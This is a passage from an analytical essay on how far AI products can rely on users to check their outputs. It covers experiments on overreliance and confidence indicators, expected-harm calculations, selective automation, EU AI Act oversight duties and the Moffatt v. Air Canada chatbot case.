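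These measures reduced overreliance, but mostly by making people rely less on the AI overall, so people also followed less of its good advice. The disclaimer did best, helping people distinguish good advice from bad on the logic questions, but not on the jars. Highlighting changed reliance least and worsened people's opinion of the AI. Withholding the answer led people to stick with their own judgment more often when they were right, but they took significantly longer. Everyone had first answered alone, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing, so these are the effects of adding a further measure.

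If a measure leads users to reject 20 more of every 100 wrong answers, but also 5 more of every 100 right ones, whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is wrong.

| AI's error rate | Extra wrong answers rejected, per 1,000 outputs | Extra right answers rejected, per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 25 |
| 10% | 20 | 45 |
| 1% | 2 | 50 |

At an error rate of 10%, the measure is worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does at least 2.25 times as much harm as rejecting a right one; at 1%, it must do about 25 times as much. Friction that made sense for an early chatbot may therefore become a nuisance as models improve, except where mistakes are very harmful. The calculation also suggests caution about the experiments, because a measure that increases doubt looks best when the AI is often wrong, and it was wrong on half of Villavicencio and colleagues' questions and three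 of Ghosh and colleagues' five plans.

Experts may need more help than other people to accept correct answers from AI. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared how tutors and people recruited online made decisions about tutoring. When the AI highlighted the relevant text, tutors failed to follow its correct advice about 20% of the time, compared with 10% for the others. Written explanations from the AI reduced underreliance, but highlighting had no clear effect. A delay or a warning would probably have worsened the tutors' main problem, which was underreliance.

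### Trusting the indicator instead of the evidence

An accuracy indicator can become one more AI output that users accept without checking. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 American adults who use AI a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, physics or a blood pressure medicine. Some answers carried a sign of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. One wrong answer gave a starting dose five times the recommended one.

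Among people who saw such a sign, right answers scored 3.77 out of 5 for perceived accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. Answers marked with high confidence also scored 3.77 and those marked with low confidence 3.62, so the arbitrary sign influenced people as much as the truth of the answer did. Both effects were small, and the sign's effect was about the same for right and wrong answers. Participants rated the answers without having to act on them, so the experiment can't show how many would have checked.

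In interviews with eight AI users, Warren and colleagues found that people disagreed about what "confidence" means. Some took 85% to mean the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to mean the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One thought that a confident chatbot had already done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". If 85% confidence means that 15% of such answers are wrong, this user will skip checks that are well worth making.

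Something similar happened in the medical experiment. People who saw a score for each reasoning step opened the sources on 32% of questions, compared with 56% of those who saw no scores, and they also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues think that the display was clear enough for people to judge the answer from it. Since they were no more accurate than the others, they had exchanged one kind of evidence for another without doing better. (Both rates are far above those in ordinary AI search, probably because the study placed the links and a search box prominently beside each answer.)

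A fallible indicator can still be useful, depending on what the user would do without it. Suppose 100 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are wrong. An indicator flags 150 answers, including 60 of the wrong ones, and users recognise 80% of the wrong answers they check.

| User's habit | Wrong answers checked | Wrong answers that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Checks 150 answers at random | 15 | 88 |
| Checks the 150 flagged answers | 60 | 52 |
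| Checks all 1,000 answers | 100 | 20 |

Someone who could check only 150 answers anyway, perhaps a busy consumer, does much better with the indicator. But it could harm a careful pharmacist who used to check everything, because checking only the flagged answers lets through more than twice as many errors.

Citations can mislead in this way too, since even random ones raised trust in the experiment described earlier. Better graphics may make the problem worse. Lee and colleagues, who built the food science system, cite a study in which experts trusted wrong AI answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

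### A friendly tone

A chatbot's tone can work like an indicator even though it doesn't reflect accuracy. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six factual questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot answered each question in either a warm or a neutral style, and half of the answers were correct. Participants could look anything up, and a browser extension recorded which pages they visited.

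People agreed with wrong answers more often when the chatbot was warm, but not because warmth changed who checked. Whether people checked depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots. Some checked no matter what the answer looked like, while others just trusted it. The researchers think warmth matters most when people are unsure, because it makes them more likely to agree.

People who checked with another AI were more accurate, but those who searched the web were not. People chose how to check, so the second AI may not have caused the difference. If checking is largely a personal habit, a clearer link or a cooler tone may do little for the people who most need help, those who never check.

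### From short experiments to everyday use

Most of these effects were measured in single short sessions. Buçinca and colleagues' participants spent about 15 minutes on the task, Villavicencio and colleagues' about 24, and Ghosh and colleagues' about an hour. People may give a warning or a delay more attention when it is new than in their third month of using the interface.

Records of everyday use exist for only a few of these measures. Quick previews seem to get more use than links. Wikipedia's desktop readers hovered over footnotes more often than they clicked references, though they rarely did either. Required confirmations become less effective over time, as the approval prompts in Claude Code did. Users approved almost all of them, and many switched them off. Doctors in hospitals similarly learn to ignore some warnings, a problem known as alert fatigue. No comparable evidence shows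 that, after months of use, people still benefit from uncertainty marks, enforced delays, answering first or questions about plans.

Providers have commercial reasons both for and against offering these features. In a survey of 1,000 American AI users by Warren and colleagues, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health advice. But people who say they want a warning may still prefer a product that interrupts them less. Measures that reduce overreliance often make a product feel slower or more complicated, so a provider that adds a delay risks losing users to competitors.

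Honest confidence indicators can also reduce users' trust when a confident answer turns out to be wrong. When Warren and colleagues told participants whether the chatbot's answer had been right, trust rose by 0.45 points on the five-point scale after a right answer and fell by 1.42 after a wrong one. It fell further if the chatbot had expressed high confidence. One interviewee said that after a confident mistake, "I would probably not use AI again". A provider can avoid this extra loss of trust by showing no indicator, or by expressing so much caution that the label tells users little. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable, because people mind following bad advice more than missing good advice.

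A provider has more to gain from making checks quicker than from adding delays or required steps, because quicker checks save the user time. They are especially valuable to customers such as lawyers, who have to check anyway and can compare tools by how long checking takes. Delays and required steps make more commercial sense for an employer, because staff usually can't switch to a rival product and the firm bears more of the loss when an error gets through.

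## When a product can rely on the user's check

A provider that leaves out a useful safeguard saves money, while its users and the people they deal with bear most of the harm from the errors that get through. Critics of this arrangement want to reverse the burden of proof, so that whoever chooses to release an AI system and profits from it must show that it is safe given how its users really behave. An instruction to check the output counts towards safety only if users follow it and catch errors when they do.

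The provider is in a better position than the user to supply evidence about a product's error rate. It chooses the model, the interface and the warnings, and one good test can benefit millions of people. A user would need hundreds of careful checks to establish that the error rate is low, and would learn about only one kind of task. Users know what a particular answer is for, but a provider can find out what people commonly use its product for.

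*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) proposes a rule of this kind for government agencies. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and give evidence that any human oversight it relies on works. It could use the algorithm only after the public had reviewed and approved the justification. A company could produce the same evidence without seeking public approval.

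### From error rate to expected harm

The principle translates into a procedure with five steps:

1. Estimate the error rate on the tasks that people will use the product for.
2. Measure the check rate and the catch rate with the intended users and the real interface.
3. Compute the escape rate from these three figures.
4. Multiply it by the number of outputs and the average harm from an uncorrected error, including harm to other people.
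5. Compare the result with the alternatives, including what users would do without the product.

Suppose a travel insurer wants a chatbot to tell customers what their policies cover. The insurer expects 100,000 questions a month, and in its tests, 5% of answers contain an error that matters. In a trial, customers check 10% of the answers and recognise half of the errors in those they check. Most uncorrected errors do no harm, but a few lead someone to travel without cover, so the average cost to the customer is £40 per uncorrected error.

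The chatbot gives 5,000 wrong answers a month. Customers check 500 of these and catch 250, so 4,750 go uncorrected. The escape rate is 4.75%, compared with 5% if nobody checked. The uncorrected errors cost customers £190,000 a month, and their checks prevent only another £10,000 in losses. The insurer could achieve the same reduction by lowering the chatbot's error rate from 5% to 4.75%.

A 10% check rate is not especially pessimistic. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people hovered over a citation for 9.8% of the answers that had one. In everyday Google searches, users clicked a source cited in an AI Overview far less often.

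Suppose staff can answer a question for £3 and make mistakes 2% of the time. The insurer could also send staff the 15% of chatbot answers that seem least certain. These contain 60% of the chatbot's errors, and staff correct 90% of the errors they receive. With no service, customers would read the policy themselves and misunderstand it 12% of the time.

| Option | Errors that get through each month | Harm to customers | Cost of staff | Total |
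|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with customers' checks | 4,750 | £190,000 | £0 | £190,000 |
| Chatbot, with customers checking twice as often | 4,500 | £180,000 | £0 | £180,000 |
| Chatbot, with uncertain answers sent to staff | 2,185 | £87,400 | £45,000 | £132,400 |
| Staff answer everything | 1,900 | £76,000 | £300,000 | £376,000 |
| No service | 12,000 | £480,000 | £0 | £480,000 |

Releasing the chatbot and relying on customers to check its answers is much better than offering no service, but sending uncertain answers to staff is better still. An insurer that counted only its own costs would not send them to staff, because it would pay the £45,000 while its customers gained £102,600.

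The calculation also works in reverse. If the highest acceptable escape rate is *T* and the error rate is *q*, users have to stop at least this share of errors:

1 − T/q

If 5% of answers are wrong and the product can tolerate errors going uncaught in 1% of answers, users have to stop 80% of the errors. They could do this by checking 90% of answers and catching 89% of the errors in them. The insurer's customers stop 5% of errors, and no plausible improvement to the warning would raise that to 80%.

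A provider may need a separate limit on errors that could kill or bankrupt someone, however rare, because an average doesn't adequately reflect such harms. Errors can also come in groups, since a chatbot that has one rule wrong may repeat the mistake to every customer who asks about it.

The check and catch rates need measuring again after each major update, because if a new model makes fewer errors, users may check less and recognise a smaller share of the errors that remain. Researchers can measure the catch rate by planting errors in a trial with volunteers, then telling them afterwards what was wrong. But people who know they are in a trial probably check more carefully than they would at home, so the measured catch rate is likely to be too high.

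### Four kinds of use

How far a product can rely on its users depends mainly on what an error could cost and how hard it is to find.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Low stakes** | A picture for a party invitation | An answer to a question about film history |
| **High stakes** | The recipient and amount of a payment that an agent has prepared | Whether two medicines are safe to take together |

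A user can see at a glance whether a generated picture suits an invitation, so the provider can safely leave that check to them. Few people will verify an answer about film history, but a mistake there usually does little harm. A provider can reasonably release a product for such low-stakes questions if it is honest that users will miss most errors.

Confirming the payment is a good use of a human check. The user knows whom they meant to pay and can compare the amount with the bill in seconds, if the interface shows both. The check works best when requests for confirmation are rare, because people approve routine prompts out of habit.

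A typical consumer cannot judge the answer about the medicines, and a wrong answer could harm the consumer. The provider therefore needs another safeguard, and a warning to consult a doctor is not enough unless the provider can show that people follow it. A pharmacist with an interaction database could check the same answer quickly, so a product may be suitable for pharmacists before it is suitable for their customers.

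A general chatbot may handle all four kinds of request in one conversation, so its provider can't decide once for the whole product whether to rely on the user's check. The provider can have the chatbot answer the film question immediately, ask the user to confirm the payment, and put its answer about medicines through a much stricter check.

### Letting the system decide some cases

Selective automation means letting the system decide the cases it is confident about and sending the rest to people. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested it in a two-stage fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. (This is Nikhil Agarwal of MIT, not the Agarwal who studied AI Overviews with Sen.) Americans recruited online judged whether statements from Wikipedia were true, and 65% of the statements were. Participants could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each correct judgment,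 and greater accuracy also raised their chance of winning $20.

The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. The researchers adjusted its scores to work as probabilities, so about 70% of the statements it rated 70% likely to be true were true.

In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the AI's probability on the screen. This let the researchers estimate *V(x)*, the chance that a person judges correctly after seeing the probability *x*. Following the AI gives the right answer with a probability of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger, so the system should decide whenever

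max(x, 1 − x) > V(x)

When the AI gave a statement a 50% chance of being true, following it was no better than tossing a coin, while people were right 62% of the time. People did worse than the AI when its probability was below 33% or above 69%. The best policy was therefore to automate those cases and leave the rest to people.

In the second stage, 2,000 new participants tried five arrangements. The table adds the accuracy of the AI alone for comparison.

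| Who decided | What people saw from the AI | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|
| People | Nothing | 68.9% |
| People | Its probability | 72.3% |
| People | One of three probability levels | 72.5% |
| The AI | – | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | Nothing | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | Its probability | 74.9% |

With selective automation, showing people the AI's probability added only 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance. People decided only the cases in which the AI was unsure, and a probability near 50% was little help to them. The AI had useful information in the other cases, but people used it poorly when they had the final say.

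The main reason was participants' overconfidence in their own findings. Of the statements that first-stage participants had rated definitely false, 29% were true. People also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when the AI's rating was most uncertain. The researchers estimated that correcting overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting neglect of the AI's information would have raised it by only 0.1.

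Selective automation also saved time. When people judged only the uncertain cases, without seeing the AI's probability, they spent about 64% less time per statement, averaged over all statements, than when they judged every statement while seeing the probability.

Here people rejected too many right answers, so having a person make every decision with the AI's help was slightly less accurate than using the AI alone. Many experiments in earlier sections found the opposite problem, with people accepting too many wrong answers. A company can't assume that adding a human check to an AI system will improve its results.

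But the threshold for "confident" is low in this experiment. The system decides a case even if the AI gives only a 70% chance that the statement is true, and three in ten of those decisions will be wrong. Automation is still better because people would make more mistakes, but a quarter of all judgments are wrong. The researchers also counted every mistake equally. A provider of medical advice would need a much higher threshold and an option to give no answer.

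People may have even less to add as models improve. Agarwal and colleagues combined their estimate of people's behaviour with new predictions from GPT-5.6 Sol, which could search the web. The model alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. They predict that accuracy would fall to 83.0% if people made every decision with the model's help, and rise to 86.7% if people decided only the 13.9% of cases best left to them, but they did not test this on people. They found that 12 of 20 apparent errors by the model came from a wrong or ambiguous answer key, so the model's real accuracy is probably higher.

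### Letting machines check machines

An automated check can examine every output, including those that people receive at home, and it applies the same test every time. In Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, the automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than the human testers did. A provider can also evaluate an automated check on thousands of examples before release, which is much harder to do with its users.

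The economist Christian Catalini and his co-authors call using AI to check AI a "tempting shortcut". Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs* that they worry two systems with the same assumptions can reinforce each other's errors. Catalini describes the result as a false sense of confidence.

Suppose a model gives wrong answers 5% of the time and an automated checker misses 20% of the errors in its tests. If the checker performs equally well in use, 1% of answers will be wrong and get through. But if half of the model's errors come from false information that the checker also accepts, and it misses all of those, the figure rises to 3%. A provider that tested the checker only on errors its staff had made up might never discover this, so it should also use real errors from the model.

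Using a checking model from another company helps only partly, because models from different companies tend to fail on the same questions, as Claude Sonnet and Gemini did in the study by Shi and colleagues. Checks that bring in new evidence, such as looking up a court case in an official database or running code on test inputs, are less vulnerable because they do not depend on what the model that wrote the output has learned. They also cost more than asking a second model, which is one reason a provider may prefer to ask the second model.

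### Expert review and other safeguards

A deployer can have experts review outputs before anyone acts on them. Experts know more than most users, but they can still defer to the AI. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their decision stands; otherwise, a second person decides.

Berger and colleagues simulated this arrangement with more than 41,000 existing human judgments from 10 datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting deepfakes. In all 10, the arrangement was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

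The gain came entirely from cases that the AI got right. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement gave the correct answer about 12 percentage points less often than people who had received the AI's advice, and 17 points less often than people working alone. People tended to make the same mistakes as the AI, so the first person often agreed with its error, and when the first person disagreed, the second often sided with the AI. The arrangement suits tasks where all mistakes are about equally serious, but it is a poor safeguard where human review is mainly meant to catch a few disastrous errors by the AI.

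Expert review may also become harder to arrange. Catalini warns of a "missing junior loop", in which AI takes over the entry-level work that people need in order to become good reviewers.

Audits need less expert time because the deployer reviews only a sample of outputs. They can find recurring errors, such as a refund rule that a chatbot keeps misstating, and one correction then protects every later customer. But they come too late for anyone the error has already reached. Because rare errors take large samples to find, the deployer should concentrate its audits on high-stakes outputs.

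Limits on irreversible actions reduce the harm from each error without requiring the user to check more often. An email program can hold an agent's messages for ten minutes before sending them, and a file system can keep deleted files for 30 days. If recreating a file takes ten hours and restoring it takes ten minutes, keeping deleted files cuts the harm by a factor of 60, as long as the user notices the deletion in time.

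If these measures are too weak or too expensive, the remaining options are to withhold the product or leave out the part that causes the problem. A chatbot could explain what a medicine is for but refuse to calculate a dose. Green argues that policymakers who don't trust an algorithm without frequent human corrections should improve it or, if they can't, stop using it.

### What European law requires

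The best-known legal rules on human oversight are Articles 14 and 26 of the European Union's AI Act. They cover high-risk AI systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review.

*Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, mainly concerns providers, who must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for law enforcement,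 migration, border control and asylum.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out deployers' own duties. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and tell people when it is used to make or assist decisions about them. If deployers have reason to think that using the system as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, they must suspend its use.

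Neither article applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems of the kinds listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The original date for stand-alone systems was 2 August 2026. Most systems already in use when the rules take effect must comply only if their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

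The regulation also softened a separate duty to train staff. Providers and deployers now have to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

The oversight rules mainly protect people whom a high-risk system could harm, such as a job applicant whose application it ranks. They assign the checking to someone the deployer has trained and authorised. They do little for a consumer who asks a general chatbot about a contract. The Act's definition of a deployer, quoted by the German engineering association VDE, excludes anyone using AI in "a personal non-professional activity". The consumer therefore has no legal duty to oversee the chatbot, and unless it counts as a high-risk system, these articles don't require anyone else to do so.

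Even for high-risk systems, the articles set no minimum for how often overseers must check output or what share of errors they must catch. Requiring that overseers be kept aware of automation bias is a weak safeguard, because even training people about it prevented only some errors in Skitka's flight simulator experiment. A regulator could still use the word "effectively" in Article 14 to ask for evidence that overseers catch errors.

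### The Air Canada chatbot

A 2024 Canadian case dealt with whether a consumer should have checked a chatbot's answer. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept applications after travel. Moffatt bought two tickets at the normal price and applied for a refund, which Air Canada refused.

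In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. The Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot. It also said that Air Canada had not explained why the linked page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

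The tribunal found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. It ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

In this case the check would have taken one click, but the tribunal did not expect the customer to make it. Moffatt had also phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking to ask about the size of the discount, and there was no evidence that its representative had corrected the chatbot's mistake. A customer who seeks a second source may still not learn that the first was wrong.

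The decision has limited legal weight. Business Law Today points out that it did not come from a court, and the tribunal handles small claims in one Canadian province. Air Canada also failed to provide the contract terms it relied on, so the tribunal did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the company. The case concerned a company's statements about its own prices, which it could easily have verified. The decision does not settle whether the provider of a general chatbot is liable for a wrong answer about another company's fares.

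Still, this kind of liability changes the incentives in the insurance example. If the insurer had to compensate customers for all uncorrected errors, sending uncertain answers to staff would reduce its own monthly costs from £190,000 to £132,400. In practice, many customers would never claim, so the incentive would be weaker.

### Who gets the blame

Green argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on government algorithms. They are based on the assumption that people can reliably oversee an algorithm's decisions, but he concluded that most research contradicts this. Such rules can therefore legitimise a flawed system, because officials and the public feel safe when a person has the final say.

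One of Green's examples is a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling on a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The court was worried about the tool's errors and biases but let judges use it in sentencing as long as they exercised their own discretion. Green objects that judges' discretion can't remove the tool's flaws, because the tool is useful only if it influences sentences, and then its errors can influence them too.

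Oversight can also shift the blame to the people using the system. Green describes a case in Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false match by a facial recognition system. The city's police chief and the companies that made the system blamed the investigators, though the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen to buy the system or to use it in this way.

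In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but in a moral crumple zone the nearest human operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

Her main historical example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators thought there was too much water in the system, so they shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. Newspapers blamed human error, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level that mattered, and the gauge the operators relied on gave a misleading reading. Managers had also ignored earlier problems with the filters, one of which clogged on the night of the accident.

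Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes but objects to holding people responsible for more than they could control. This is a useful test for AI products too. A lawyer who cites an invented case could have looked it up in seconds, so blaming the lawyer is largely fair. A patient who receives a wrong dose from a chatbot may have had no practical way to discover the mistake. Warning the patient that the chatbot can make mistakes does not give them a way to detect one, though it may help the provider avoid blame.

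Green's evidence comes mainly from government decisions, such as sentencing and policing, and he wrote before ChatGPT existed. Some kinds of human review work, especially when the fault is visible and the reviewer has time to look for it. That is compatible with his proposal, which would allow human oversight wherever an agency has evidence that it works.

### The cost of strict release rules

Strict rules can also do harm by denying people a useful product. In the insurance example, customers lose £480,000 a month without the chatbot because they misunderstand their policies, and £190,000 a month with it. If a regulator delayed the release for six months while the insurer gathered better evidence, the delay would cost customers £1.74 million.

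An imperfect assistant may also be better than what its users would otherwise have. In the fact-checking experiment, people with the AI's help judged 72.3% of statements correctly, compared with 68.9% without it, even though they used its advice poorly. Berger and colleagues compared the same people with and without AI advice in five datasets and found that the weakest, average and strongest performers all did better with it.

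The comparison is fair only if it reflects what people would do without the product. In the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, many people without AI admitted that they didn't know the answer, and someone who admits this may then ask an expert.

A product that reduces errors on average can also make some users worse off. Suppose 70% of a medical chatbot's users would otherwise guess and be wrong 20% of the time, while the other 30% would ask a pharmacist and be wrong 1% of the time. Without the chatbot, 14.3% of all users would act on a wrong answer. If the chatbot's escape rate is 5%, releasing it cuts that figure by almost two-thirds but makes a wrong answer five times as likely for people who would have asked a pharmacist. The provider could reduce this harm by directing them to a pharmacist whenever one is available.

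Being better than the user's current option also doesn't justify leaving out a worthwhile safeguard. Even without staff review, the insurer's chatbot is better than nothing, but the review reduces the total cost by another £57,600 a month.

Requiring in-depth tests of every product would favour large companies, which can more easily afford them, so the amount of evidence required should depend on the stakes. A tool that makes pictures for invitations needs very little, while one that advises on medicines needs a great deal.

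A gradual release can supply some of this evidence without keeping the product from everyone. The insurer could offer its chatbot to 2% of customers for a month, have staff review all 2,000 answers for about £6,000, and contact anyone who received a wrong one. The review would give a reasonable estimate of the error rate, but customers would check only about 10 of the 100 wrong answers. If they caught five of those, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 80%. To measure it properly, the insurer would need a separate trial with planted errors.
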